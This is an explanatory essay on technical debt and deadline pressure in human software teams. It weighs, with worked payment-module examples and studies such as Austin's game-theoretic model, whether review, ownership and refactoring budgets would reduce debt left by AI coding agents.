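# Deadline Pressure and Technical Debt in Human Software Teams as an Analogy for AI Coding Agents

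## Technical debt and the argument from human teams to AI agents

Technical debt is code or design that is quicker to produce now but makes later changes harder. The term comes from human teams, where programmers short of time ship something that works and leave the awkward parts for later. Language models that write software can leave similar code behind. People who supervise these models have turned to the remedies human teams use: a second reader for each change, a long-term owner for each part of the code, and time set aside for repairs. Whether those remedies suit models depends on why people take on technical debt and how far those reasons apply to models.

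A code base is all the source code of a software product. Teams usually keep it with a test suite, a collection of small programs that run parts of the code and check the results. To change the code base, a programmer submits a pull request, a proposed change that someone can check before the team merges it. Many teams work in sprints, fixed periods of one to four weeks that end with the team showing finished work. Refactoring means rewriting code to make it easier to understand and change while keeping its behaviour the same. A coding agent is a language model that reads, writes and runs code over many steps with little human guidance. A person describes a task in ordinary words, and the agent edits files, runs the tests and tries again until it has something to hand over.

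### Principal and interest

The debt metaphor comes from the programmer Ward Cunningham, whose team at Wyatt Software built a program for managing securities portfolios. *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992) compares shipping first-time code to borrowing money. A little debt speeds a team up if the team soon repays it with a rewrite. Otherwise, "Every minute spent on not-quite-right code counts as interest on that debt", and enough debt can bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill. The principal is the work needed to put the code right, and the interest is the extra work that each later change takes until then.

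Suppose a team needs a payment module, the part of an online shop that charges customers. A sound version, in which each sale can specify its currency, takes 5 days to build. A programmer who writes the euro directly into every calculation needs only 2. Customers in the euro area notice no difference, but each later change to the module (a refund, a discount, a new tax rule) takes half a day longer, because whoever makes it must first find and work around the places where the code assumes euros. That extra half day is the interest on the debt, and the 4 days it would take to remove the shortcut later are the principal.

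The shortcut saves 3 days at the start, but that saving is gone after six changes. After n changes the quick module has taken 2 + 0.5n days, compared with 5 for the sound one. The shortcut is a good decision for a prototype that the team throws away after two changes, because it takes 3 days in all instead of 5. If the shop keeps the module for years and changes it twenty times, the shortcut is a bad decision, because the quick version takes 12 days, more than twice as long as the sound one.

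Removing a shortcut later limits the loss but doesn't eliminate it. A team that removes it after k changes has spent 6 + 0.5k days, which always leaves it at least one day behind a team that built soundly. In exchange, it gets a working module three days sooner, which may be worth a good deal. *Reframing Technical Debt* (Avgeriou, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2025), a manifesto from a workshop at the German research centre Dagstuhl, lists a contractual release date and early user feedback among the legitimate reasons to take on technical debt.

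Once the shortcut is in the code, the half days already spent cannot be recovered, so only future changes matter in deciding whether to remove it. Removal takes 4 days and saves half a day per change, so it is worthwhile if the team expects more than eight changes. A shortcut in code that nobody touches can stay there for good. Martin Fowler, a widely read writer on software design, notes in *Technical Debt* (2019) that a bank charges interest as time passes, whereas the interest on technical debt falls due only when somebody works on the code. He also warns that nobody can measure the effort involved objectively, and that estimates of it are poor. The principal, the work needed to remove a shortcut, can also change over time. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in the Embedded Systems Industry* (Li, Soliman and colleagues, 2022) cites a measurement in which 42 to 44% of the shortcuts that programmers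 had acknowledged in writing came to need more work to repair, while 8 to 14% came to need less.

Teams often overlook a third option between the sound build and the quick one. In *Managing Technical Debt* (2008), Steve McConnell, head of the consultancy Construx Software, describes an application that needs five reports. Custom code for them takes 10 days. The database's built-in report generator takes 2, but each further report then takes half a day longer, and a later switch to custom code takes 12 days. The third option, which takes 4 days, is to use the built-in generator with a thin translation layer in front of it. This removes the interest, the extra half day on each later report, and lets the team postpone the switch indefinitely. The team recovers the two extra days after four further reports. In the payment module, the equivalent would be to keep the currency in one named place.

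Nobody knows in advance how many changes a module will see. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari (2026), in *Strategic Technical Debt*, a theoretical paper without data, put this uncertainty into a rule for new products that may fail. The quick build is the better choice when

$$C_r - C_s > \delta\,[\,pD + (1-p)\,\Delta\Pi\,]$$

Here $C_r$ and $C_s$ are the costs of the sound and the quick build, $D$ is the cost of repayment, and $p$ is the probability that the product succeeds and the team has to repay. $\Delta\Pi$ is the extra value that a team could salvage from the sound code if the product failed, and $\delta$ discounts later costs. For the payment module, with no discounting and nothing to salvage, the condition becomes 3 > 4p, so the shortcut makes sense if the chance of success is below 75%. This assumes that a successful team repays at once; any interest before then lowers the threshold.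 Now suppose that the sound module would save the team 3 days on its next product if the shop failed. The right-hand side becomes 3 + p, and the shortcut is not worthwhile however small the shop's chance of success.

The rule covers only shortcuts that would do no harm if the product failed. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari propose asking whether a shortcut would have harmed the venture if it failed tomorrow. A hard-coded currency would not have, but a security hole in the same module can do damage while the trial is still running. They call that kind of debt toxic.

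The break-even point is a ratio, 3 days saved over half a day of interest per change, so a coding agent that did every step ten times faster would leave it at six changes. Agents would change whether the shortcut is worthwhile only if they sped up some steps more than others. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) argues that they may, since language models show growing promise at automated refactoring. If an agent cut the time to remove the hard-coded currency from 4 days to 2 and changed nothing else, the quick build plus immediate repair would take 4 days, against 5 without the shortcut. The shortcut would then be right even for a module that stays in use for decades, provided someone ordered the repair.

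### Debt that nobody chose

These calculations all assume that programmers know when they are taking a shortcut, but often they do not. McConnell's blog post *Technical Debt* (2007), which preceded his longer paper, distinguishes unintentional from intentional debt. Unintentional debt arises when a design turns out badly, a junior programmer writes poor code, or a company buys another and inherits its problems. Intentional debt comes from a decision to favour the present over the future. One category of intentional debt is the hundreds of tiny shortcuts, such as vague names and missing comments, that pile up like charges on a credit card. McConnell argues that these bring no net benefit even within the first release, and advises against taking any shortcut too small to record on the team's list of debts.

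Fowler (2009), in *Technical Debt Quadrant*, crossed McConnell's distinction with another, between prudent and reckless debt. The payment module can illustrate all four combinations.

| | Deliberate | Inadvertent |
|---|---|---|
| **Prudent** | The team weighs the later cost, hard-codes the euro to meet a launch date, and schedules the removal. | The team builds the module as well as it knows how, and a year later sees what the design should have been. |
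| **Reckless** | The team could build it soundly but thinks it cannot spare 3 days, although Swiss customers are due next month. | The programmer does not know that scattering a currency through the code causes trouble. |

Fowler thinks debt in the top right cell is inevitable, even for excellent teams, because programmers learn what a system needs by building it. Cunningham had a similar idea from the start. Bloggers had taken him to recommend writing bad code now and good code later. In his 2009 video *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, he replied that he was never in favour of writing code poorly. He favoured shipping code that reflects a partial understanding, provided it is clean enough for the team to rework as the understanding improves. On this account, debt is the gap between what the team has learned and what the program expresses.

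Some writers would exclude the bottom row from the definition. The blog post *A mess is not a technical debt*, which Fowler attributes to "Uncle Bob" (the programmer Robert C. Martin), reserves the term for a reasoned trade-off that a team carries out cleanly. Fowler replied that debt is a metaphor, so what matters is whether it helps people think and talk about design problems. He regards a mess as a reckless debt with crippling interest.

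This disagreement matters for code that a model wrote. If debt requires a considered decision, then someone must show that an agent makes such decisions before calling its hard-coded euro a debt. Avgeriou and colleagues avoid this problem by adopting a definition from an earlier Dagstuhl seminar, which defines debt by its effects, as constructs that are expedient in the short term and can make future changes more costly or impossible. Under this definition, the hard-coded euro is debt whether a person or an agent wrote it. They add that teams must manage debt however the software was produced, including when AI generated the code.

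The definition also excludes flaws that do not raise the cost of change, a distinction that Avgeriou and colleagues complain many tools ignore. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), a study of AI-written code in real projects, takes a wider view and counts code smells (patterns that suggest poor maintainability), correctness errors and security problems. A high count therefore shows that the code has flaws, but not how much later changes will cost.

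Defining technical debt by its effects leaves out its causes, however. The same line of code can result from a calculated risk, haste or ignorance, and a remedy that works for one cause may do nothing for another.

### The argument

The reasoning that leads from human teams to agents has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Human programmers take more shortcuts under deadline pressure, that is, when they have less time than a task seems to need.
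2. They do so because the later cost lies outside what others judge them on.
3. Coding agents are in a position alike in that respect.
4. Code review (someone other than the author reads and approves a change), code ownership (a named person or team has lasting responsibility for part of the code) and refactoring budgets (working time for improving code without adding features) reduce debt in human teams by changing that position.
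5. So they can do the same for agents.

A programmer has two days left in the sprint to finish the payment module. On Friday her manager will see whether it takes payments, but not the half days of extra work that hard-coding the currency adds to later sprints, perhaps for a colleague. She hard-codes the euro. An AI agent receives the same task with a test suite that checks whether a customer can pay in euros. Both versions pass, and whoever requests the next change bears the extra half days.

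Premise 1 has the most familiar support. Ramač, Mandić and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence, Common Causes and Effects of Technical Debt*, surveyed 653 practitioners in six countries, who named deadlines as a cause more often than anything else. But deadlines appear only in premise 1, and the argument applies the explanation in premise 2 to agents. It therefore requires that the evaluation of an agent's work leave out the extra work it causes later, not that the agent be short of time, let alone feel hurried.

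Premise 2 therefore needs the most scrutiny. If people under pressure take shortcuts mainly because they overlook things, and would do so even if their managers counted every half day, then premise 3 could be true and still give the argument little support, because the similarity it asserts would not be the one that produces debt. The inadvertent column of Fowler's quadrant raises a similar problem. A programmer who does not know that scattered currencies cause trouble will not stop scattering them because someone has made her answerable for the results. She needs to learn about the problem, or a colleague needs to spot it.

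Some technical debt in AI-written code can be explained without the analogy, because the deadline puts pressure on the person using the AI. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), a survey of practitioners, one respondent described pushing AI-generated code without review because of deadline pressure. *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* (2026), a review of academic and practitioner literature, found 13 sources that describe developers quickly adopting AI suggestions whose implications they do not understand. Premise 1 applies directly in such cases because the developer is human. The survey respondent's case is also a problem for premise 4, because the respondent skipped the review that was supposed to catch the debt.

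The step from 4 to 5 is an argument by analogy, and it supports using a remedy on agents only if the remedy would work on them by the same mechanism. Ownership is an example. If a programmer knows that the payment module will be hers for the next two years, she will lose the half days herself, so she has a reason to spend the 3 days now. This works because she will still be there and would prefer not to lose the time. If an agent begins the next task with no trace of this one and is not affected by lost time, calling it the owner of the module gives it no such reason. Naming a human owner who has to clean up after the agent could still work, because that person would have the same reason as the programmer.

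Review is a more mixed case because it could reduce debt in at least two ways. A reviewer may notice the hard-coded euro and send the change back, in which case the author only has to correct it. Or the author may avoid the shortcut because she expects a colleague to read the code and cares what they think. Catching mistakes this way could work on agents even if the expectation of review doesn't change how they write code.

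A remedy might also help agents in some way that has no human counterpart. Evidence for this would have to come from trials with agents, and the record of human teams would add little. Models of mixed teams do not have to address this question. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), a simulation for choosing how many agents and people to employ, includes a refactoring agent that reduces technical debt on its own, while architectural problems wait for human attention. This may well be realistic, but the simulation takes the refactoring agent's success as an input, so its results are not evidence for step 5.

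## What deadline pressure does to human programmers

Premise 1 is that programmers take more shortcuts when they have less time than a task seems to need. Researchers have studied time pressure in software work since the 1980s, but most looked at speed, effort or defects, and few checked whether the resulting code was harder to change. Much of the evidence on this premise is therefore indirect.

Pressure is partly a matter of perception. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*, a systematic review by Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2019), found two kinds of definition. Some researchers define pressure as a person's sense that time is scarce for the task. Others define it as schedule compression, the percentage cut from a project's normal duration. The two can differ. If a manager cuts a ten-day schedule to eight days, the compression is 20%, but a programmer who expects to finish in six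 will feel no pressure.

### Why scarce time changes how people work

The simplest explanation is the speed-accuracy trade-off. People make more errors when they decide faster, and biologists have observed the same in ants and bumblebees. A programmer who has two days for a payment module instead of five would check fewer cases and miss more problems. She would leave these flaws inadvertently, without weighing the present against the future.

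A deadline can also help. According to the early twentieth-century Yerkes-Dodson law, arousal (mental activation) improves performance up to a point and then harms it. A moderately tight deadline should therefore get better work out of a team than a loose one or an impossible one. The evidence that loose deadlines harm performance is mixed. *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (Kuutila, Mäntylä et al., 2017) describes an experiment with auditing tasks, which like programming need attention to detail. Performance fell as pressure rose, and fell further on the more complex of two tasks, but low pressure did not harm it. The experimenters thought their laboratory tasks might not have lowered arousal enough to show the effect.

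Tunnelling is the effect closest to technical debt. Mullainathan and Shafir argue that people short of a resource such as time or money value short-term goals over long-term ones. Kuutila and colleagues give the example of engineers who choose whatever is quick to implement, regardless of how long the software has to last. Scarcity also brings focus, which may stop the same engineers from polishing a feature more than anyone needs. The programmer who hard-codes the euro might also drop an elaborate settings page that no customer asked for, and dropping it creates no debt.

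Other researchers think that the kind of pressure matters as well as the amount. They distinguish a challenge, such as the sense that finishing on time is important, from a hindrance, such as an impossible schedule or constant switching between tasks. Lohan and colleagues surveyed 119 software developers and found that teams that felt challenged made better decisions, while hindrance had no notable effect. However, they measured decision quality by the teams' own confidence and consensus, which a team can have even when its decision is bad.

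None of these accounts covers how other people judge the work, which is how premise 2 explains the damage. The larger the share of the damage that comes from the speed-accuracy trade-off, the less of it premise 2 explains.

### Faster work and more defects

Kuutila and colleagues screened 5,414 sources for their 2019 review and kept 102 papers, many of which are cost models, surveys or simulations. Among the papers that measured actual outcomes and tested them statistically, seven found that time pressure made people more efficient, two found that it made them less efficient, and two found that efficiency rose and then fell as pressure increased. Nine found lower quality under pressure and three found higher quality. Kuutila and colleagues conclude that small to moderate pressure makes development more efficient, and that pressure reduces quality, probably because people spend less time on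 the work.

The count goes by the direction of each result, even when the result isn't statistically significant, because several results just short of the usual threshold would together be good evidence. This makes the count rough, since it also includes results that could easily be due to chance. For example, one of the nine papers that found lower quality is Agrawal and Chari's study of projects at the highest level of a standard process maturity scale. Schedule pressure was associated with lower quality in that study, but the p-value was 0.4, so a difference at least that large would occur about 40% of the time if pressure had no effect.

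In an experiment by Mäntylä and colleagues, students reviewed requirements (descriptions of what a program should do) and wrote test cases, with pressure created by rewarding those who finished sooner. The experiment produced 97 observations from 54 people, according to *Racing Against the Clock* (Edbert, Codabux and Verdecchia, 2025). The hurried students found more defects per unit of time (p = 0.002). They found fewer in total, but that difference could be chance (p = 0.342), and their test cases were about as good as the other students' (p = 0.922).

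Mäntylä and Itkonen found clearer harm from time pressure in another experiment, on manual testing. Testers with restricted time found significantly fewer defects, though more per hour. Mäntylä and Itkonen calculated that several hurried testers could together find about as many defects as unhurried ones with 59% less effort, although someone would then have to remove the duplicates.

Pressure does not always make people faster. When Topi and colleagues reduced the time available for writing database queries, participants produced correct queries no more quickly, and on the simple task they got fewer right (p < 0.001). The researchers suggested that participants had no good way to speed up this work. In defect records from a telecoms company, time pressure was listed as the root cause of 40% of all defects, but of 70% of algorithmic defects, where the program computes something wrongly or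 inefficiently, and of only 17% of defects where a required function was missing or wrong. From these two studies, Kuutila and colleagues cautiously infer that algorithmic work gains least from time pressure and suffers most.

They also report that knowledge softens the effect of pressure, but the evidence conflicts. In one study, accounting professionals did better under time pressure while students did worse. In an experiment by Ramanujan and colleagues on short software maintenance tasks, pressure improved performance more for people with little knowledge (16%) than for people with a lot (6%). Pressure cut the time for changing undocumented programs by 20% but made no difference for documented ones.

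In all these experiments, the researchers scored the work when participants handed it in, and no one had to build on it afterwards. Researchers scoring this way would mark down a payment module that fails to charge customers, but not one with the euro hard-coded into every calculation, because that module meets all the task's requirements.

Studies inside companies come closer to the shortcuts in premise 1. Lavallée and Robillard observed a telecoms company where a technical problem needed a company-wide solution, but at least 12 development teams applied the same cheap patch instead to protect their own budgets. Anyone who later wants the proper solution has to find and replace every patch. This is the clearest case of debt in the review, and it also fits premise 2, since the cost of the missing solution fell outside each team's budget. However, the study covers only one company, and the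 constraint was money rather than time.

Other studies describe the work that people skip. In interviews by Rahmandad and Weiss, developers under pressure worked harder but began to leave out code reviews, unit tests (tests of small parts of the code) and documentation. Cao and colleagues heard that teams largely ignored refactoring and cut back on unit testing. In a survey of 226 people about software reviews, time pressure was the most cited obstacle, named by 75%. Missing tests count as debt if debt is defined by its effects, because the next person to change the code has to find out by hand what the change broke. These reports also complicate premise 4, because code review and refactoring are supposed to reduce debt but are among the first things a hurried team gives up.

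In an eye-tracking experiment by Fehrenbacher and Smith, participants chose software to purchase, and those under time pressure spent less effort on details. However, participants searched the information best when they were under time pressure and also had to justify their choice in writing. Buying software is a different task from writing it, but the result suggests that expecting to explain a decision can offset some of the carelessness that haste produces.

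Most of the cost and simulation models in the review assume that compressing a schedule increases the total effort a project needs, whereas most of the empirical studies found higher efficiency. Kuutila and colleagues suggest that both may be right, with gains in the short term and losses later. Technical debt would produce that pattern, but their explanation remains a conjecture because the studies that measured gains did not follow the code for long enough to detect any later losses.

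### Budget pressure and schedule pressure

Nan and Harter (2009), in *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time*, separated two constraints that other studies often merge. A customer can insist on an earlier date, a smaller budget, or both. They measured schedule pressure as the share of the estimated time that the customer had negotiated away:

$$P = \frac{T_{\text{estimated}} - T_{\text{negotiated}}}{T_{\text{estimated}}}$$

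If a team estimates ten months and the customer gets it down to eight, P is 0.2. Nan and Harter expected both kinds of pressure to have a U-shaped relation to effort and to cycle time (the time from the first day of design until the customer accepts the product). A regression can represent such a curve as

$$\text{effort} = a - bP + cP^2$$

With b and c positive, effort falls until P reaches b/2c and then rises. The analysis covered 66 projects and controlled for their size, complexity, quality and process maturity. Kuutila and colleagues report the results for the two pressures separately, with the correlations for defects taken from the paper's appendix.

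| | Cycle time | Effort | Defects relative to size |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Budget pressure** | Falls, then rises (p = 0.05) | Falls, then rises (p = 0.01) | Fewer (correlation −0.51) |
| **Schedule pressure** | Falls (p = 0.01) | Falls (p = 0.07) | More (correlation 0.51) |

A somewhat tight budget was therefore associated with less effort, and a very tight one with more. Projects under more schedule pressure took less time and effort but had more defects. Nan and Harter had expected time and effort to rise again under high schedule pressure, but found no such increase. The defect correlations don't account for other differences between projects, so they are weaker evidence than the rest of the table.

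The effect of schedule pressure is not settled. The earlier paper *The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development* (Nan, Harter and Thomas, 2003) reported a U-shaped relation for schedule pressure too, and no significant effect on quality. Kuutila and colleagues trust it less because it omits details such as the number of projects.

Both papers measure projects only up to delivery. A team that hard-coded the euro would appear in this table to have finished quickly and with little effort, since the extra half days come after the customer has accepted the module. The measure of pressure also misses estimates that are too low. According to Kuutila and colleagues, time pressure usually comes from errors in estimating cost, for instance because managers have no records of similar projects or cannot defend a cautious estimate. At one company, some engineers admitted that estimating had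 turned into guessing what managers and the customer wanted. If a team estimates ten months, the customer agrees to ten, and the work needs fourteen, P is zero even though the team is four months short.

### What programmers blame

In the survey by Ramač and colleagues, programmers named deadlines more often than any other cause of technical debt, with 170 mentions. Respondents described an example of debt that had significantly affected one of their projects, then gave its immediate cause in their own words and anything else that had contributed. They also listed up to five causes that they thought most likely to lead to debt in general. At least two researchers had to agree on how to classify the answers.

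Tight deadlines led the list of causes with 170 mentions, but at most 26% of the 653 respondents named them. The causes fell into eight categories with 2,400 mentions in total. Planning and management, which includes deadlines, had 725 mentions, methodology, which includes not performing tests, had 389, and lack of knowledge had 311. By these figures, tight deadlines are one common cause of debt among many.

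The survey shows that experienced people in six countries independently think of deadlines when they explain debt. It cannot show that deadlines produce more debt than generous schedules would. Every respondent started from an example of debt, so the data contain no projects that met a tight deadline without debt, and none that had plenty of time and accumulated debt anyway. Deadlines are also a comfortable explanation, since somebody else usually sets them. Debt may also cause deadline pressure, because delivery delay was the most cited effect of debt, and a team that is late because of old debt will feel pressed. The survey did not cover whether the debt was intentional, so the answers cannot distinguish a calculated shortcut from a mistake.

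Other surveys asked different questions and got different answers. Ernst and colleagues asked 536 practitioners to rank 14 listed causes of technical debt, and immature architectural choices were a key one. Nugroho and Chaudron asked why code departs from its design, and meeting a deadline was the weakest of the factors they listed. According to 27% of the responses, a deadline never caused such departures.

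A result from Ramač and colleagues may help reconcile these surveys. Causes in the planning and management category were more likely than others to occur with test debt, such as planned tests that nobody ran, and less likely to occur with design debt. This category also includes poor leadership and bad planning, so the pattern is not about deadlines alone, but it agrees with the interviews in which hurried developers skipped tests and reviews.

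### Looking for pressure in the code

Potdar and Shihab (2014) looked for debt in source code instead of asking people about it. They searched the comments of four large open-source projects for self-admitted technical debt, meaning shortcuts that programmers mark as such, usually with a word like TODO or FIXME. According to the summary of the study in *FIXME* (Muse, Nagy and colleagues, 2022), time pressure did not correlate with the amount of admitted debt. If pressure produces shortcuts and programmers admit to a steady share of them, the two should have correlated.

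The way studies measure pressure is a likely weakness. A repository, the stored history of a project's code, records what changed and when but not how pressed anyone felt, so researchers who use one have to infer pressure from other evidence, such as how close a release was. Kuutila and colleagues concluded in 2019 that nobody had yet reliably detected time pressure within a single project, whether by mining repositories, analysing the emotional tone of messages or attaching sensors to people.

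Random error in a measure pulls a correlation towards zero. In the standard formula,

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

where $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the reliabilities of the two measures, meaning the share of the variation in each that reflects what it is supposed to measure. Suppose that pressure and shortcuts truly correlate at 0.4, that a quarter of the variation in the pressure measure is real, and that about half of the variation in the comment count is. The observed correlation would then be about 0.14, which is easy to miss in four projects.

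Another possibility is that open-source projects exert too little pressure for the effect to appear, since volunteers who miss a date have no manager to answer to. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Google pays many of the developers of Chromium OS, one of the four projects. But even paid developers can have soft deadlines. When Firefox moved to rapid releases, it did not have more bugs, although it did have more "showstoppers". In their 2017 review, Kuutila and colleagues suspected that a deadline has less effect, or none, when a late feature can wait for the next release.

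Hurried programmers may also document a smaller share of their shortcuts. In a survey by Tang and colleagues, lack of time or budget was the most common reason for not recording the reasoning behind a design, and a TODO comment is a small record of that kind. Suppose that an unhurried team takes ten shortcuts and marks 40% of them with comments, while a hurried team takes sixteen and marks 25%. Both teams leave four comments, so a count of comments would show no effect even though the hurried team took 60% more shortcuts.

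Developers also add or omit comments admitting debt for reasons unrelated to pressure. About half of the developers whom Cassee and Di Penta surveyed thought it better to discuss such debt in an issue tracker, a separate list of tasks and bugs, than in the code. Kashiwa (2022) found that 28 to 48% of these comments were added during code review, and that 20% were added because a reviewer asked for them. A careful team with demanding reviewers could therefore have more of these comments than a careless one.

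The null result may also be right for this kind of debt. Muse and colleagues examined 361 comments in which developers admitted to debt in code that communicates with databases. Developers introduced most of this debt late in a project's history, mainly while fixing bugs and refactoring. Some bug fixes are urgent, but teams tend to drop refactoring when they are in a hurry.

Edbert and colleagues used static analysis, the automatic inspection of code without running it, which does not depend on developers admitting to debt. They chose eight open-source projects with regular release dates and analysed the last version of each day, covering about 12,300 changes and 371 releases. They used a tool called SonarQube to estimate how many minutes it would take to fix all the code smells it detected in each version. In some projects this estimate rose before more than half of the releases, while in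 others it stayed roughly the same. Changes and bug reports could also become more frequent as deadlines approached.

These results support premise 1 for only some projects, and the measure is crude. The estimate includes the debt's principal but not its interest. It is a total, so it also rises when a code base grows. The deadlines varied in how demanding they were. Jenkins, one of the eight, releases every Tuesday, so a feature that misses a release is a week late, whereas a feature that misses one of Kubernetes's three yearly releases may wait months.

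### What survives of premise 1

The best-supported claim about deadline pressure is that people short of time check less and let more defects through, at least in testing and in work that depends on getting an algorithm right. According to interviews and surveys, they also skip tests, reviews, documentation and refactoring. Missing tests and postponed refactoring make later changes take more work, so to that extent hurried programmers leave more technical debt.

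There is much less evidence that deadline pressure makes programmers choose a quick design over a sound one, as in the payment module. The evidence is mainly the telecoms company's repeated patch, the explanations programmers give afterwards, and a rise in debt in some of the projects that Edbert and colleagues measured. Potdar and Shihab's null result weakens this part of the premise but does not refute it, because both pressure and debt are hard to measure from a repository. Tighter deadlines also may not always lead to more shortcuts. *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (Austin, 2001) showed in a formal model that adding slack does not always preserve quality.

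The evidence supports a version of premise 1 in which programmers facing a firm deadline often leave out work whose absence won't be noticed at the deadline, and sometimes also choose a quicker design. Premise 2 would lead us to expect this, since a manager would not see on Friday that the work was missing. But tunnelling would produce the same pattern even if nobody were judging the programmer.

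## Why a developer takes a shortcut that costs the team more later

According to premise 2, programmers under pressure take shortcuts because others don't judge them on the problems this causes later. A trade article, StickyMinds' *Will tighter deadlines improve software quality*, quotes a developer who had reached the same view: "No one ever, ever got a bad review for shoving out sloppy, unmaintainable software." The developer added that programmers were criticized for low productivity if they spent too much time on testing.

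INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001), a press release from an operations research society, describes a more deliberate case. Developers writing software for a new manufacturing plant knew that a failure would be expensive. When they fell behind, they took a shortcut that they expected to crash the system eventually, by which time their part in it would be less obvious. They met the deadline. A few months later the software failed as expected, and the unplanned shutdown cost more than a late installation would have. This was strictly a hidden fault, not technical debt, because it caused a crash instead of making changes harder. But ignorance cannot explain the developers' choice, because they expected the crash.

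### Austin's model

In *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development*, Robert Austin of Harvard Business School built a game-theoretical model of when developers take shortcuts. Two developers report to the same manager and compete for promotion and pay. Each has a task whose deadline is unrealistic with probability $u$. A developer with a realistic deadline does sound work. A developer with an unrealistic one can do sound work and report a delay, or take a shortcut and deliver on time. She does not know whether her colleague's deadline is realistic. The manager cannot see shortcuts, and Austin assumes that nobody will trace a later failure to the developer who caused it.

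A developer who is late while her colleague is on time takes a penalty of $K$, the damage to her career. If both are late, neither looks bad and the penalty is zero. Shortcuts hurt the company's reputation, and each developer's penalty for this is $Q_1$ if one of them took a shortcut and $Q_2$ if both did. $K$ is the largest of the three penalties and $Q_1$ is the smallest.

Suppose her colleague always does sound work. If she does the same, she suffers only when she is late and he is not, so her average penalty is $u(1-u)K$. If she takes the shortcut whenever her deadline is unrealistic, it is $uQ_1$. Sound work is therefore the better choice when

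$$u > 1 - \frac{Q_1}{K}$$

In *Impact of time pressure on software quality*, Basten, Müller and colleagues (2021) tested the model with $K = 4$, $Q_1 = 2$ and $Q_2 = 3$, which puts the threshold at 0.5. The developer's average penalty per task on either side of the threshold is then as follows.

| Unrealistic deadlines | Her choice | Colleague does sound work | Colleague takes shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
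| 40% | Sound work | 0.96 | 2.40 |
| 40% | Shortcut | 0.80 | 1.44 |
| 60% | Sound work | 0.96 | 3.60 |
| 60% | Shortcut | 1.20 | 2.04 |

When 40% of deadlines are unrealistic, a developer loses less by taking the shortcut, whatever her colleague does. Both developers therefore take shortcuts and lose 1.44 each, although they would lose only 0.96 each if both did sound work. When 60% are unrealistic, each developer does better by matching what the other does. Both doing sound work and both taking shortcuts are then stable outcomes, and Austin assumes that the developers settle on the one that is better for both.

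Austin's result about slack follows from this threshold. When the share of unrealistic deadlines is below it, developers take a shortcut at every such deadline, so a manager who relaxes schedules until the share falls from 40% to 20% halves the number of shortcuts. But a manager who relaxes schedules until the share falls from 60% to 40% goes from no shortcuts to 40 in every 100 tasks, because lateness is now unusual enough to be embarrassing while impossible deadlines are still common. By the same reasoning, a manager can eliminate shortcuts by setting deadlines so aggressive that almost everyone misses them.

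According to INFORMS, Austin also recommends that managers add time to the best estimate for planning and subtract time from it to set the developer's deadline, which they can present as a stretch goal that few people regularly meet. If the best estimate for a payment module is five days, a manager might plan for seven and ask for four. This works only if missing the four-day deadline doesn't count against the developer at her next review.

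Kuutila and colleagues included Austin's paper in their review because of its subject, although it has no empirical evidence. They also cite a finding that 60 to 80% of software projects overrun. If common lateness were enough to remove the stigma, shortcuts should be rare in such an industry. Austin's model still allows for frequent shortcuts there, because the threshold depends on the penalties. If the penalty for looking bad is ten times the penalty from a colleague's shortcut, the threshold is 90%. Projects also overrun for many reasons, and a project can be late even when developers hand in their tasks on time.

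### Paying students to choose

Basten and colleagues ran two experiments with students near the end of a university software development course. Participants worked in pairs, received eight points per round less any penalties, and exchanged their points for money. In one experiment, 48 students chose between high and low quality over 48 rounds, changing partners halfway through. In the other, 124 students solved small HTML programming tasks over 11 rounds. The table shows what they did, with the last column calculated from the reported counts.

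| Experiment | Unrealistic deadlines | Chose sound work when the deadline was unrealistic | Shortcuts per 100 deadlines of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract choice | 40% | 24.6% | 30 |
| Abstract choice | 60% | 58.0% | 25 |
| Abstract choice | 75% | 56.3% | 33 |
| Abstract choice | 90% | 78.7% | 19 |
| HTML tasks | 40% | 42.5% | 26 |
| HTML tasks | 50% | 55.4% | 24 |
| HTML tasks | 70% | 62.9% | 27 |
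| HTML tasks | 90% | 60.3% | 36 |

As Austin's model predicts, students facing an unrealistic deadline were more likely to do sound work when such deadlines were common. But some still took shortcuts above the model's 50% threshold. Basten and colleagues conclude that the real threshold is higher and that constant pressure can help quality, though they add that a 90% rate of unrealistic deadlines might be unworkable in practice.

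The last column is less encouraging for a manager, who cares about the total number of shortcuts. Impossible deadlines give developers more occasions to take one, and in the HTML experiment that outweighed their greater willingness to report delays. The statistical support is also weaker there. The differences are highly significant if every decision counts as a separate observation, but each pair made many decisions. When Basten and colleagues compared pairs instead, the trend in the HTML experiment was not statistically significant (p = 0.173).

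Payoffs clearly influenced the students' choices but did not fully determine them. At 40%, where the model predicts a shortcut at every unrealistic deadline, students still chose sound work in a quarter of the choices in the abstract experiment and more than two fifths of those in the HTML experiment. Several students in the abstract experiment changed their behaviour in the final round because their partner could no longer retaliate. Participants also knew the penalties in advance, so the experiments show how people respond to known payoffs, but not whether programmers at work face similar ones.

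### The chance of getting caught

Code review and ownership might help teams trace shortcuts to the developers who took them, which Austin assumes nobody does. Derek Jones points out in his blog *The Shape of Code* that with regular reviews, someone is more likely to notice a shortcut if only one developer is taking them, although two developers who both take shortcuts may keep quiet about them.

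A simpler rule, which is an illustration and not Austin's, adds the chance of getting caught and ignores the colleague. A developer takes the shortcut when

$$pC < qD$$

Let $p$ be the chance that someone traces the shortcut to the developer, and $C$ her loss if they do. Let $q$ be the chance that sound work misses the deadline, and $D$ her loss if it does. Suppose that for the programmer with the payment module, $p$ is 10%, $C$ is 30, $q$ is 60%, and $D$ is 10.

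| Situation | $pC$ | $qD$ | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 × 30 = 3 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | Shortcut |
| Review raises $p$ to 0.3 | 0.3 × 30 = 9 | 6 | Sound work |
| Ownership raises $C$ to 80 | 0.1 × 80 = 8 | 6 | Sound work |
| Slack lowers $q$ to 0.2 | 3 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | Sound work |

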